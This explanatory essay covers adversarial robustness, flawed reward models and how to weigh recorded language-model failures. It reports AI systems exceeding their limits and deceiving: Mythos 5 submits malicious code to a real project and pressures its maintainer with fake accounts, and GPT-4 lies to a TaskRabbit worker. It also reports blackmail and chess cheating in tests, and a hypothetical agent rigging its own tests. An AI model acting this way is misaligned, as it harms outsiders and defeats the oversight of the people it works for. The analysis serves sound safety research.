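|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 87.03% | 49.25% | 38.8% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 59.53% | 31.1% |
| Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 53.42% | 22.0% |

Fog is an unusually bad case for adversarial training. Croce and colleagues say that adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10 when results are averaged over many kinds of image damage. One $L_\infty$-trained network in their tables, which also had extra training data, gets 82.82% of damaged images right, compared with 73.46% for the ordinary network. On damaged ImageNet photographs, the adversarially trained network they list gets 36.09% right, slightly less than the ordinary network's 39.48%.

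Robustness seems to carry over best to other small changes. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that changes to design and training that improved $L_\infty$ robustness also improved robustness to $L_2$ attacks and to $L_1$ attacks, which limit the sum of all the pixel changes, even though the networks had not been trained on either kind. So a good score inside one ball is some evidence of robustness to other small changes, but it can be badly misleading about robustness to fog or a line across the image.

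### What the errors show about the network

Another defence of this research doesn't depend on attackers. Carlini, in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI safety researchers, shows a photograph of a tabby cat that a network recognises with 88% confidence. After a change that people can hardly see, the network labels it guacamole with 99% confidence. He doesn't consider this a real threat ("No one is going to turn cats into guacamole"), but he thinks the example is "pointing to something fundamental" about how easily machine learning models can be made to fail.

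In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues made a similar example, an image that looks exactly like a horse but that a network classifies as a dog. The image must have contained whatever the network was using to recognise dogs, though people can't see it. This discovery about what the network learned would be just as interesting if nobody ever attacked a classifier.

Gilmer and colleagues largely accept this. They suggest that researchers present work on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security, and say that errors are worth removing no matter how someone found them. But they deny that an interesting error is enough to establish a security threat.

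Carlini also gives a reason to study attackers even when the worry is accidents. If an adversary can't cause a failure on purpose, it won't happen by chance either. The reasoning is sound if the adversary searches well and the accidental inputs come from the same set that the adversary searched. Foggy photographs don't meet the second condition, because they lie outside the ball that the adversary had to search.

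The first condition is also hard to meet. Carlini shows this with a defence from a leading computer security conference. The defended network classified 92% of images correctly, but under the defence paper's own attack, accuracy rose to 100% on the images tested. An attack that raises accuracy is almost certainly moving in the wrong direction. Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. According to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers had shown by 2018 that 18 published defences were weaker than reported.

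### When can a user know that the answer is right?

Philosophers use the concept of safety to ask how much a merely possible error should matter. A belief is safe in this sense if it could not easily have been false, regardless of whether anyone gets hurt. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, asks when someone who relies on a classifier can know that its answer is correct, and argues that a high success rate is not enough. A person who reads 8:14 off a stopped clock at exactly 8:14 has a true belief but doesn't know the time, because the belief could easily have been false.

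"Easily" refers to how different the world would have had to be, which the distance between two images doesn't measure. Suppose a hospital uses a network to detect Covid from chest X-rays. If the patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, almost every pixel might have changed, but the world would have been nearly the same. If a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with a copy of a sick patient's, the network would have received the same pixels as it did for the sick patient, but in a very different world.

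Vandenburgh concludes that knowledge doesn't require adversarial robustness. Visitors to a zoo can know that they are looking at a zebra, although a painted mule would fool them, because zoos don't normally paint mules. But in a region full of fake barn fronts, a driver looking at a real barn doesn't know that it is one. Whether people can gain knowledge from a classifier likewise depends on how likely an attack is where they use it. A hospital can protect its users' knowledge by keeping outsiders away from the X-ray files, without changing the network. A social media company can't control what people upload, so Vandenburgh accepts that it may need a robust network.

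This explains why the same counterexample can matter in one place and not in another. But it requires estimating how likely an attack is, and that likelihood can change quickly, as it did for KataGo when people learned the ring attack.

### When a certificate is mistaken for security

The opposite mistake is to treat a proof about the ball as a proof that the system is secure. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) accuse certified robustness researchers of this mistake. These researchers calculate a radius around an input within which the network's answer cannot change. Cullen, Montague and colleagues say today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security.

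One common method, randomized smoothing, adds Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ to many copies of the input and returns the class that the network chooses most often. Suppose the winning class gets at least a share $p_1$ of the votes and the runner-up at most $p_2$. No change with an $L_2$ length below

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

can then alter the answer. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.99$ and $p_2 = 0.01$, the certified radius is 1.16. The guarantee holds with high probability, because the shares come from a random sample.

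The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives the same class three-quarters of the time whatever the input. With two classes and $\sigma = 0.5$, this useless classifier gets a certificate of radius 0.34 for every input.

An attacked image can have a certificate too. A deployed system has only the image that arrives, so it certifies that image and not the original. If an attacker has moved a photograph well into the region of a wrong class, the system will certify the wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate by itself gives no information about whether somebody has tampered with the input.

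That is correct as long as nobody knows how far the attacker can go. If the limit is known, the certificate is more useful than it sounds. Suppose that an image arrives with a certified radius of 0.5 and that the attacker can't have changed it by as much as 0.5. The original then lies inside the certified ball, so the network would have given it the same answer. This guarantee doesn't cover the boxing pirate, who has no such limit.

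The choice of distance also matters. In $d$ dimensions, an $L_2$ certificate of radius $r$ covers all $L_\infty$ changes only up to $r/\sqrt{d}$. With a radius of 0.5, this limit is 0.009 for a CIFAR-10 image, or about 2.3/255, well short of the 8/255 that researchers usually test. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, the limit is a third of one brightness level. Rotating or shifting the picture usually changes it by more than the certificate covers.

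Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that certificates can do harm. They recommend showing the certified radius only to trusted users, because an attacker who sees it learns where not to look for errors. They also expect companies that have something called a guarantee to neglect other protections. They consider the reply that any improvement helps and that present users are specialists who understand the limits, but they answer that non-specialists will eventually rely on these systems and may misread the word "certified". This is plausible, but it is a prediction about how people will behave, and they cite no case of a company dropping its other protections.

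### Benchmark scores in 2026

The most closely watched score is the share of CIFAR-10 test images that a network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack at radius 8/255. The best score among the networks that Croce and colleagues list rose from 59.53% in 2019 to 65.87% in 2020, 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. The 2024 network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, still led RobustBench in April 2026. Recent improvements to smaller networks have been slight. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) raised the score of one widely used design from 67.31% to 67.86%, or 55 more images out of 10,000.

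Bartoldson and colleagues had predicted slow progress. They estimated that scores will level off near 90% however large the networks become, and that reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 leading graphics processors. They estimated that humans also score about 90%, because some of the attacked images no longer match their labels, so a network that scored 100% would be misidentifying those images.

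Researchers have made faster progress on ImageNet with far more data and bigger networks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the previous $L_\infty$ record by 11.4 percentage points with a very large network and a web-scale image collection. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. The highest ImageNet score in Croce and colleagues' table is 59.68%, so the table doesn't include the latest results.

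A better attack can lower any of these scores. A network called MeanSparse scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. A stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%, and RobustBench now ranks it second. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) still calls it the most robust model, based on the older figure.

Bunzel mainly studies how much accuracy robust networks lose on unaltered images. He compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. Where he could find figures for an ordinary network of exactly the same design, the robust networks were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The network at the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking does better than most, at 93.68%, but the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.50%. The robust one therefore makes almost 13 times as many mistakes, though differences in design and training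 data account for some of this gap.

How much a higher score helps a deployed system depends on what attackers can submit. If they must use one particular photograph and stay inside the ball, the rise from 71.07% to 73.71% lowers their average chance of success from about 29% to 26%. If they can choose the photograph, as a spammer can, they need to try 3.8 photographs on average instead of 3.5. If they can crop or re-film the picture, the score doesn't measure their chances. A company choosing software to catch pirated boxing matches would learn more from testing it on cropped and re-filmed video than from the score.

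## Does an error in an AI system's values matter if nobody is looking for it?

KataGo's weakness became dangerous once somebody looked for it. Some researchers worried about catastrophes from advanced AI think that a system could find the errors in its own values without any attacker. "Values" here means whatever the system uses to score possible plans or outputs, often a reward model, which is a neural network that engineers train to predict which outputs people would prefer. These researchers argue that if image classifiers with excellent test results still mislabel adversarial examples, a reward model probably gives high scores to some terrible plans, and a capable planner will find them.

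The argument needs four premises:

1. Errors exist. The system's values give some bad plans high scores.
2. The system searches. It compares many plans and chooses by score.
3. The search favours errors. Overrated bad plans beat the good ones.
4. The result is severe. The chosen plan does great harm, and isn't just a disappointment.

An adversarial image supports only the premise that errors exist. Even that support is by analogy, because an image classifier doesn't score plans.

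### What image errors suggest about learned values

A network can get nearly every test image right while relying on patterns that people can't see, as Ilyas and colleagues' network did when it classified a horse as a dog. A reward model learns from examples in much the same way. It may have learned to recognise something that usually accompanies good results, and nobody would notice until one occurred without the other.

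A planner uses its values to search for the highest-scoring option, much like searching billions of images for the one that a face detector scores highest. That image might not look like a face at all. Image generators seem to be evidence against this concern, because they draw realistic faces although no programmer gave them a list of what a face contains. Learning from data can therefore capture details that people would forget to specify. But generators produce typical images, which is a different task from searching for the highest-scoring one.

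Adversarial training can also make a classifier's errors less strange. In 2023, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo attacked classifiers they had trained to resist small changes to images. They allowed changes of up to 30 in $L_2$ distance, while two typical photographs in the collection are about 130 apart. These changes also altered what people saw in the images, at least at a brief glance, but random changes of the same size did not. So training may be able to fix the worst errors of image networks.

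Adversarial training may not work for plans, however. It needs the right answer for every altered input. For images, researchers get that answer by assuming that a small change leaves the label the same. There is no such rule for plans, and a planner isn't restricted to small changes. People would have to judge very strange plans correctly, and they might get those wrong too.

Other reasons to expect errors have nothing to do with images. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) says that reward models are never perfect, because good human labels are scarce and goals like safety are hard to turn into a number. But some imperfections are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. All its scores are wrong, but it still ranks the outputs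 correctly, so choosing the highest score finds the best output.

### One bad plan in a million

Suppose a grader mistakenly gives its top score to one plan in a million, and no good plan scores as high. A single random plan is one of these errors with probability $10^{-6}$. If the system draws $n$ plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score, the probability of an error is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^n.$$

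| Plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan is an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The formula is the same as the one for a rare failure in a heavily used service, but the consequence is different. A service that fails once in ten million uses works every other time, whereas this system carries out only one of the ten million plans, and that one is almost certainly an error. This happens even though the system only sorts plans by score and no part of it searches for errors.

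The result depends heavily on the assumption that no good plan gets the top score. Suppose instead that one plan in a thousand deserves it. Among ten million plans, about 10,000 good ones and 10 bad ones then get the top score, so a system that picks among them at random chooses a bad one only 0.1% of the time. If the task is so hard that only one plan in a billion deserves the top score, the bad plans that get it outnumber the good ones by a thousand to one. The same grader can therefore be safe on easy tasks and dangerous on hard ones.

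A system can also choose less aggressively by picking at random from the best-scoring 1% of all plans. The chance of an error is then at most one in 10,000, but the system gives up most of the benefit of finding the best plan.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts have studied a milder form of this problem. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average. This is because the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value was overestimated.

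The reference article *Optimizer's curse* quotes a simple example in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. With a million such options, it would be about 4.9.

A decision-maker can be disappointed without being harmed. In this example the choice does no harm, because the options are equally good. Suppose now that the true values also follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of a million estimates is then about 6.9 above the average option, and the true value of that option is about half as far above it, at 3.4. The decision-maker is disappointed by 3.4 but still gets an excellent option, and comparing more options would lead to an even better one.

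Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates, which in this example means moving every estimate halfway towards the average. This removes the expected disappointment but doesn't change the choice, because the options stay in the same order. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they replaced some faulty simulation results but kept the finding that disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get farther apart.

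The optimizer's curse by itself is therefore a weak argument for catastrophe. When errors are moderate and equally likely for every plan, more searching still helps, but it does harm when a few errors are much larger than the real differences between plans. An example is the grader that gives one bad plan in a million a higher score than any good plan can get.

### Would a capable system look for its own errors?

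Some AI safety researchers argue that a system built to get the highest possible score would search for errors. Suppose engineers want an AI system to keep a lake clean, and they design it to find the plan that an inspector would rate highest. If cleaning the lake and deceiving the inspector would earn the same rating, the system has no reason to prefer cleaning. If deception would earn a higher rating, the system will choose deception. With a cleverer inspector, the system would still be looking for the plan with the highest rating. The engineers would have to make the inspector's judgement reliable for every plan the system could come up with, and these researchers think it wiser not to build such a system.

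On one view, it is better to build an AI system that aims at a clean lake. The system has to evaluate plans, and its idea of a clean lake will be imperfect. But when it considers deceiving an inspector, it predicts that the lake will stay dirty, so it rejects the plan. Similarly, someone saving for a house doesn't look for ways to misread their bank statement, even though a forged one could probably fool them. On this view, a system's values can be good enough even if they couldn't withstand a determined attack, because the system has no reason to attack them.

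Critics reply that a system's own planning exploits an error in its values, as an attacker would. Suppose the system learned from photographs and counts any clear blue water as clean. Blue dye costs less than removing the pollution and works faster. If the system compares ways to get what it counts as a clean lake, it will choose the dye, even though it never looked for a flaw in its values. Engineers can correct the tricks that turn up during training, but a new setting may make new ones possible.

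Defenders answer that no real planner compares every plan, because there are far too many. It mostly considers approaches that have worked before, such as tracing the source of the pollution, and these lead to clean lakes and seldom to blue dye. The critics' best response is that people will want advanced AI because it finds solutions nobody has thought of, and a search broad enough to find those may also find the dye.

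Both sides accept that the values contain errors, but they disagree about how many plans the system compares and how common errors are among them. By the earlier calculation, a system that considers 1,000 familiar plans has a 0.1% chance of choosing an error if one in a million of them is an error. A system that considers ten million unfamiliar plans is much more likely to choose one. Nobody has measured the number of plans or the error rate for a highly capable planner, and both depend on how engineers build it.

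Training can favour errors even if the finished system never searches for them. Training with a reward model makes many small adjustments to the system, each of which tends to raise its score. These adjustments will strengthen any habit that the reward model overrates, whether or not the system is aiming for a high score.

### Helper models that the main system can exploit

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* uses the term "helpers" for machine-learning systems, such as reward models, that engineers use to train or check a main system. Most plans for making advanced AI safe rely on a helper. FAR.AI argues that these helpers will probably have exploitable errors, as KataGo did, and that several of the plans would then fail. The danger depends on whether the main system can exploit the helper and whether anything pushes it to do so. The ratings below are FAR.AI's subjective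 judgements.

| Plan | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the main system to score well with a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, where AI helps people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Train the main system to imitate examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification, where a model answers hard questions by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
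| Use the helper only to audit the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Training a system with a reward model partly rewards it for finding the reward model's errors. People can correct these errors as they appear, but the system may find new ones faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool people too. Imitation is safer because training doesn't reward the system for going beyond the examples, but for the same reason its ability levels off at around human level. In imitative amplification, the model has an incentive to avoid questions that would confuse its copies, but one bad answer could still spread to all the answers that depend on it.

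Engineers may stop a training run or change its settings when an auditing tool raises an alarm. This selects for systems that don't set off the alarm, even if the tool isn't used to train them directly and neither the engineers nor the systems are trying to fool it. Suppose the tool wrongly passes 5% of dangerous systems. If engineers keep making dangerous systems and testing each one, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the first 20 will pass.

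FAR.AI worries less about errors in the main system. An outsider might still trick a system with good goals, but the system wouldn't be working against its users and might be able to repair its own weaknesses. In 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve the robustness problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI was most hopeful about training methods that would still work with a flawed helper.

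This argument strengthens the premise that the system searches, because it identifies plans that make searching part of training. It does not measure how much harm would follow.

### Experiments with over-optimised reward models

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a small numerical example. A model can give three answers, A, B and C, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model also responds to an irrelevant feature, which C has much more of, and scores the answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It correctly ranks A above B but puts C, the worst answer, first.

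Suppose the model gives A 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%, and engineers use best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With one answer, the average true quality is 0.75. With five, it rises to 0.87, because at least one is usually A, which outscores B, and C seldom appears. With 100 it falls to 0.58, and with 1,000 to 0.40, because C almost always appears and gets the highest score. The reward model therefore improves the answers when $n$ is small, but makes them worse when $n$ is large enough for its rare error to show up often.

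In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar rise and fall in experiments. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the amount of training data affects the peak. They trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of two answers, then used each model to choose among up to 8,192 answers to new questions. A much larger reward model supplied the comparisons, and its scores stood in for the answers' true quality.

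The highest true quality Aouad and colleagues could reach grew only slowly with the number of comparisons $M$, roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take $600^4$, or about 130 billion, comparisons. This supports the premise that search favours errors, at least once it outgrows the reward model's data. But they fitted their formula to the peaks, so it doesn't predict how far quality falls beyond them. They also used another model, not people, to judge "true" quality.

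Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, true quality can change in four ways as the search grows: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Which one happens depends on how the reward model's errors relate to its scores, so it can't be predicted just from knowing that there are errors.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors among the highest-scoring answers matter most. In the paper's mathematical model, a reward model that ranks the best 10% of answers correctly soon leads to nearly ideal results, even if it misgrades all the others. A reward model that misgrades the best answers can look fine under light optimisation but do badly under heavy optimisation.

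This supports the premise that search favours errors, but it doesn't support the claim that the result is severe. In one of the paper's cases, the reward model ranks the best answers in reverse order. If it does this to the best 10%, the paper's formula implies that unlimited optimisation leads to answers at the bottom of that group, which are still better than 90% of the original model's answers. The result would be disastrous only if the reward model gave a terrible answer a top score.

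Zhang and colleagues also trained language models using rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model checks. When they refined the rubrics by comparing several very good and varied answers, the trained model's win rate against a stronger model on medical questions rose from 21.7% to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the initial rubrics and judged which answers won, so part of the gain may reflect its biases. But scores on a separate medical test based on experts' criteria also improved, from 0.300 to 0.351.

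Training can do much more damage when the reward model is poor. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points during training. It went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The reward rose, but it was almost uncorrelated with whether the answers were right. This is strong evidence that optimisation can reward the wrong thing, but weaker evidence about what happens when a good reward model has a few rare errors.

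A search can also raise a score without changing the quality of the work. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports an experiment by Wahi (2026) in which changing a model's instructions raised the measured quality of its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects. None of these experiments tests the premise that the result is severe.

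### How bad could the result be?

Researchers often measure a system's failure by how far it falls short of the best possible result. A system can fall well short of that and still be useful, so Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a different scale. It runs from the baseline value, which is how things would go if nobody deployed the system, to the orthogonal value, which is how they would go if the world's future had nothing to do with what people want. We can write the degree of catastrophe as

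$$\frac{V_{\text{baseline}}-V_{\text{system}}}{V_{\text{baseline}}-V_{\text{orthogonal}}}.$$

A score of 0 means that the system did no net harm, and 1 means that it undid everything that makes the present world better for people than an arbitrary one. A robot that knocks over a vase would score slightly above 0, as would a legal model that gives bad advice. A model optimized against a reward model beyond the point where its answers are best may still give better answers than the original model did, in which case the score is negative and using the reward model is worthwhile.

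*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, examines when a mistaken objective would lead to catastrophe. They acknowledge that most known cases of AI systems exploiting their objectives are benign, but describe a hypothetical exception. A coding agent runs the software for a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. By contrast, an agent acting at random would probably not get even one software change accepted.

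They also prove a theorem about an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed score based on outcomes. In a simplified version, a share $q$ of all possible outcomes is safe, and any particular outcome is achievable with probability $p$. For the agent to produce a safe outcome with probability at least $v$, where $v$ is greater than $q$, its score must contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

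$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{q}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right].$$

The factor $1/p$ appears because the score has to identify many safe outcomes, since any single one may be impossible to achieve.

If one outcome in a million is safe and the agent should reach a safe one at least half the time, the bracket comes to about 9 bits. If each outcome also has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the total is about 9 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so 9 million bits would take at least 30 times as many comparisons as Aouad and colleagues used in their largest experiment. If the chance of being achievable is one in a billion, at least 9 billion comparisons would be needed. Nobody knows the right values of $p$ and $q$ for a real system, and a reward model built on a language model may already have learned a lot about people's preferences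 from text.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes that share the same value, but the groups are still independent of each other. Real preferences have much more structure. The prediction of catastrophe also depends on assuming that nearly all outcomes are far worse than the present, which is close to assuming that the result will be severe. The theorem is best read as describing conditions under which all four premises would hold at once.

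Limiting the search can help even under these conditions. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a score with very little information about what people want can improve on the present if engineers choose it well and keep the agent close enough to harmless default behaviour. They mention that engineers already do something like this by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour and by stopping its training early. Both methods also limit how much good the system can do.

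## What does one recorded failure of a language model show?

The argument about flawed values relies mostly on analogies and small experiments. Transcripts of language models in use today, which record what a model read, wrote and did, are more direct evidence. A transcript of a model attacking a stranger's computer is a counterexample to the specification "the model does not attack strangers". But such specifications are usually informal, so what the transcript refutes depends on how someone fills in the details.

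### What "the model does not do X" leaves out

The statement "The model does not deceive people" doesn't define a set of inputs or a set of acceptable outputs. It is unclear whether the inputs include requests to lie or tests with the safeguards switched off, and someone has to judge which answers count as deception.

In a famous example from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the model told a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, that it was a blind person. It was trying to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the web browser for the model. The episode therefore refutes the claim that GPT-4 never lies to a stranger, but not the claim that it never comes up with such a plan by itself. OpenAI didn't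 publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

### Why "never" and "rarely" need different evidence

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, or piece of a word, and the software usually draws one at random. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the answer to prompt $x$ shows the unwanted behaviour, $D$ the operating distribution and $\rho$ a chosen tolerance. Then

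$$\text{never: } p(x) = 0 \text{ for every } x \in \mathcal{X} \qquad\qquad \text{rarely: } \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,] \le \rho.$$

One recorded failure on a prompt in $\mathcal{X}$ disproves the claim that the model never fails on such prompts. But that claim was almost certainly false already, because the last step of the model's calculation usually gives every word a probability above zero. Any text therefore has some chance of appearing unless the software discards unlikely words. A guarantee usually has to come from the system around the model. For example, an agent (a model that can use tools such as a web browser) can't contact a stranger if its computer has no network connection, whatever it writes.

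The claim that a model rarely fails is about a rate, so refuting it with a transcript of one failure requires knowing how many runs there were. If the true rate were one in a thousand, 20 runs would have only a 2% chance of including any failures. One failure in 20 runs would therefore be good evidence of a higher rate, but one in ten million would not. A transcript published without the number of runs shows only that the rate is above zero.

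A record with no failures, by contrast, can support the claim that a model rarely fails but can't establish that it never will. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body where they work, has since tested newer models. It warns that these tests can't show that a model will never undermine safety work, because they cover few scenarios and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. One of the newer models, Mythos Preview, continued sabotage about twice as often as an earlier model.

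### Apes, anecdotes and contrived scenarios

Summerfield and colleagues, who also work at the institute, argue that researchers studying AI scheming read too much into single transcripts. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want an AI system to have. The group compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language.

A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. They didn't work out how often such a combination would occur by chance. The excitement faded after Herbert Terrace, a psychologist, recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

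Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research also relies on striking examples, and on scenarios that push the model towards bad behaviour. In one experiment, a model working for a fictional company learned from an email that an employee was having an affair, and sometimes used this to blackmail them. The experimenters acknowledged that they had left the model no other way to reach its goal. The result shows that the model can blackmail someone, but gives little evidence of how often it would do so in an ordinary office.

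They also think that an alarming story can make a dull result look important. Suppose a model is told to answer as many questions as possible and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps answering. This may look like resistance to human control, but a model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better might waver in the same way, and nobody would worry about that.

These criticisms don't apply equally to every experiment. In a chess study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating. They object to the study's wider definition, which also counted unexpected moves, even though these may just be bad moves.

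### What an existence proof settles

Some of the criticised researchers claimed less than their readers did. One group showed a model trading on inside information in a simulated company and then hiding this from its manager. The group called its single example an "existence proof" and drew no conclusions about how likely the behaviour was.

One genuine example is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, even if the scenario was contrived. Other researchers can also use it to decide what to count. Anthropic gives this as the purpose of its own case studies, which include agents altering records and hiding code changes. With a concrete case, developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

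Summerfield and colleagues reply with the example of a tennis player who calls a ball out when it was in. One bad call could be cheating or an honest mistake, and only a pattern of calls can show which. This is right if the question is whether the player cheats. But one bad call, whatever the reason for it, is enough to refute the claim that the player never makes one. The two sides are partly arguing about different claims.

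They also reject the idea that researchers should accept weaker evidence because scheming could be catastrophic. This seems right too, because people can take precautions against an unlikely disaster without exaggerating its probability. A regulator might reasonably act on a 1% risk, but needs to know that the risk is 1% and not 50%.

### One incident at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models had access to the real internet, and the testers had turned off some of the usual safeguards. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

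In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project unrelated to the exercise, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have reached anyone who installed the software.

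Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21% of the model's 43 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36%. The other models account for the tenth, out of 79 runs. The 21% applies to this exercise, with internet access and without safeguards, and it includes unsanctioned actions of any severity.

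Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the worst run (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). During long tasks, the software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 steps, while another program without internet access generated simulated responses to its actions.

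In separate copies of the same situation, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer instead of letting it continue. With about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when allowed to continue, it went on attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

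These replays show that a lack of information alone doesn't explain the attack, but they don't measure how often the model would reach that point. If it reached that point in 1 run out of 43 and then always attacked, the overall attack rate would be 2.3%.

### Rates in new scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and ran eight models on them to find out whether the behaviour was specific to one situation. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not.

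| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

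OpenAI made the GPT models, and Anthropic made the others. Two models scored zero, but GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring because that model might attack if attacking were easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because its runs often reached the limit on how much text the model could handle.

This answers much of Summerfield and colleagues' criticism, because it replaces one striking transcript with counts, varied scenarios and comparisons between models. But the scenarios are still artificial. The researchers designed them to resemble a situation in which a model had already gone wrong, so 60% is not the rate at which Mythos 5 attacks people in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more informative than any individual rate.

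### When the model recognises the test

A model that notices it is in a simulation may attack because it expects no real victim, which would make the measured attack rate too high. The rate could also be too low, because a model that suspects a test of its good behaviour may refrain from attacking.

We can calculate how much this could matter. Let $r$ be the measured rate, $a$ the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, and $u$ the rate in the remaining runs. The rate in the runs where it recognises the test must lie between 0 and 1, so

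$$\frac{r-a}{1-a} \;\le\; u \;\le\; \frac{r}{1-a}.$$

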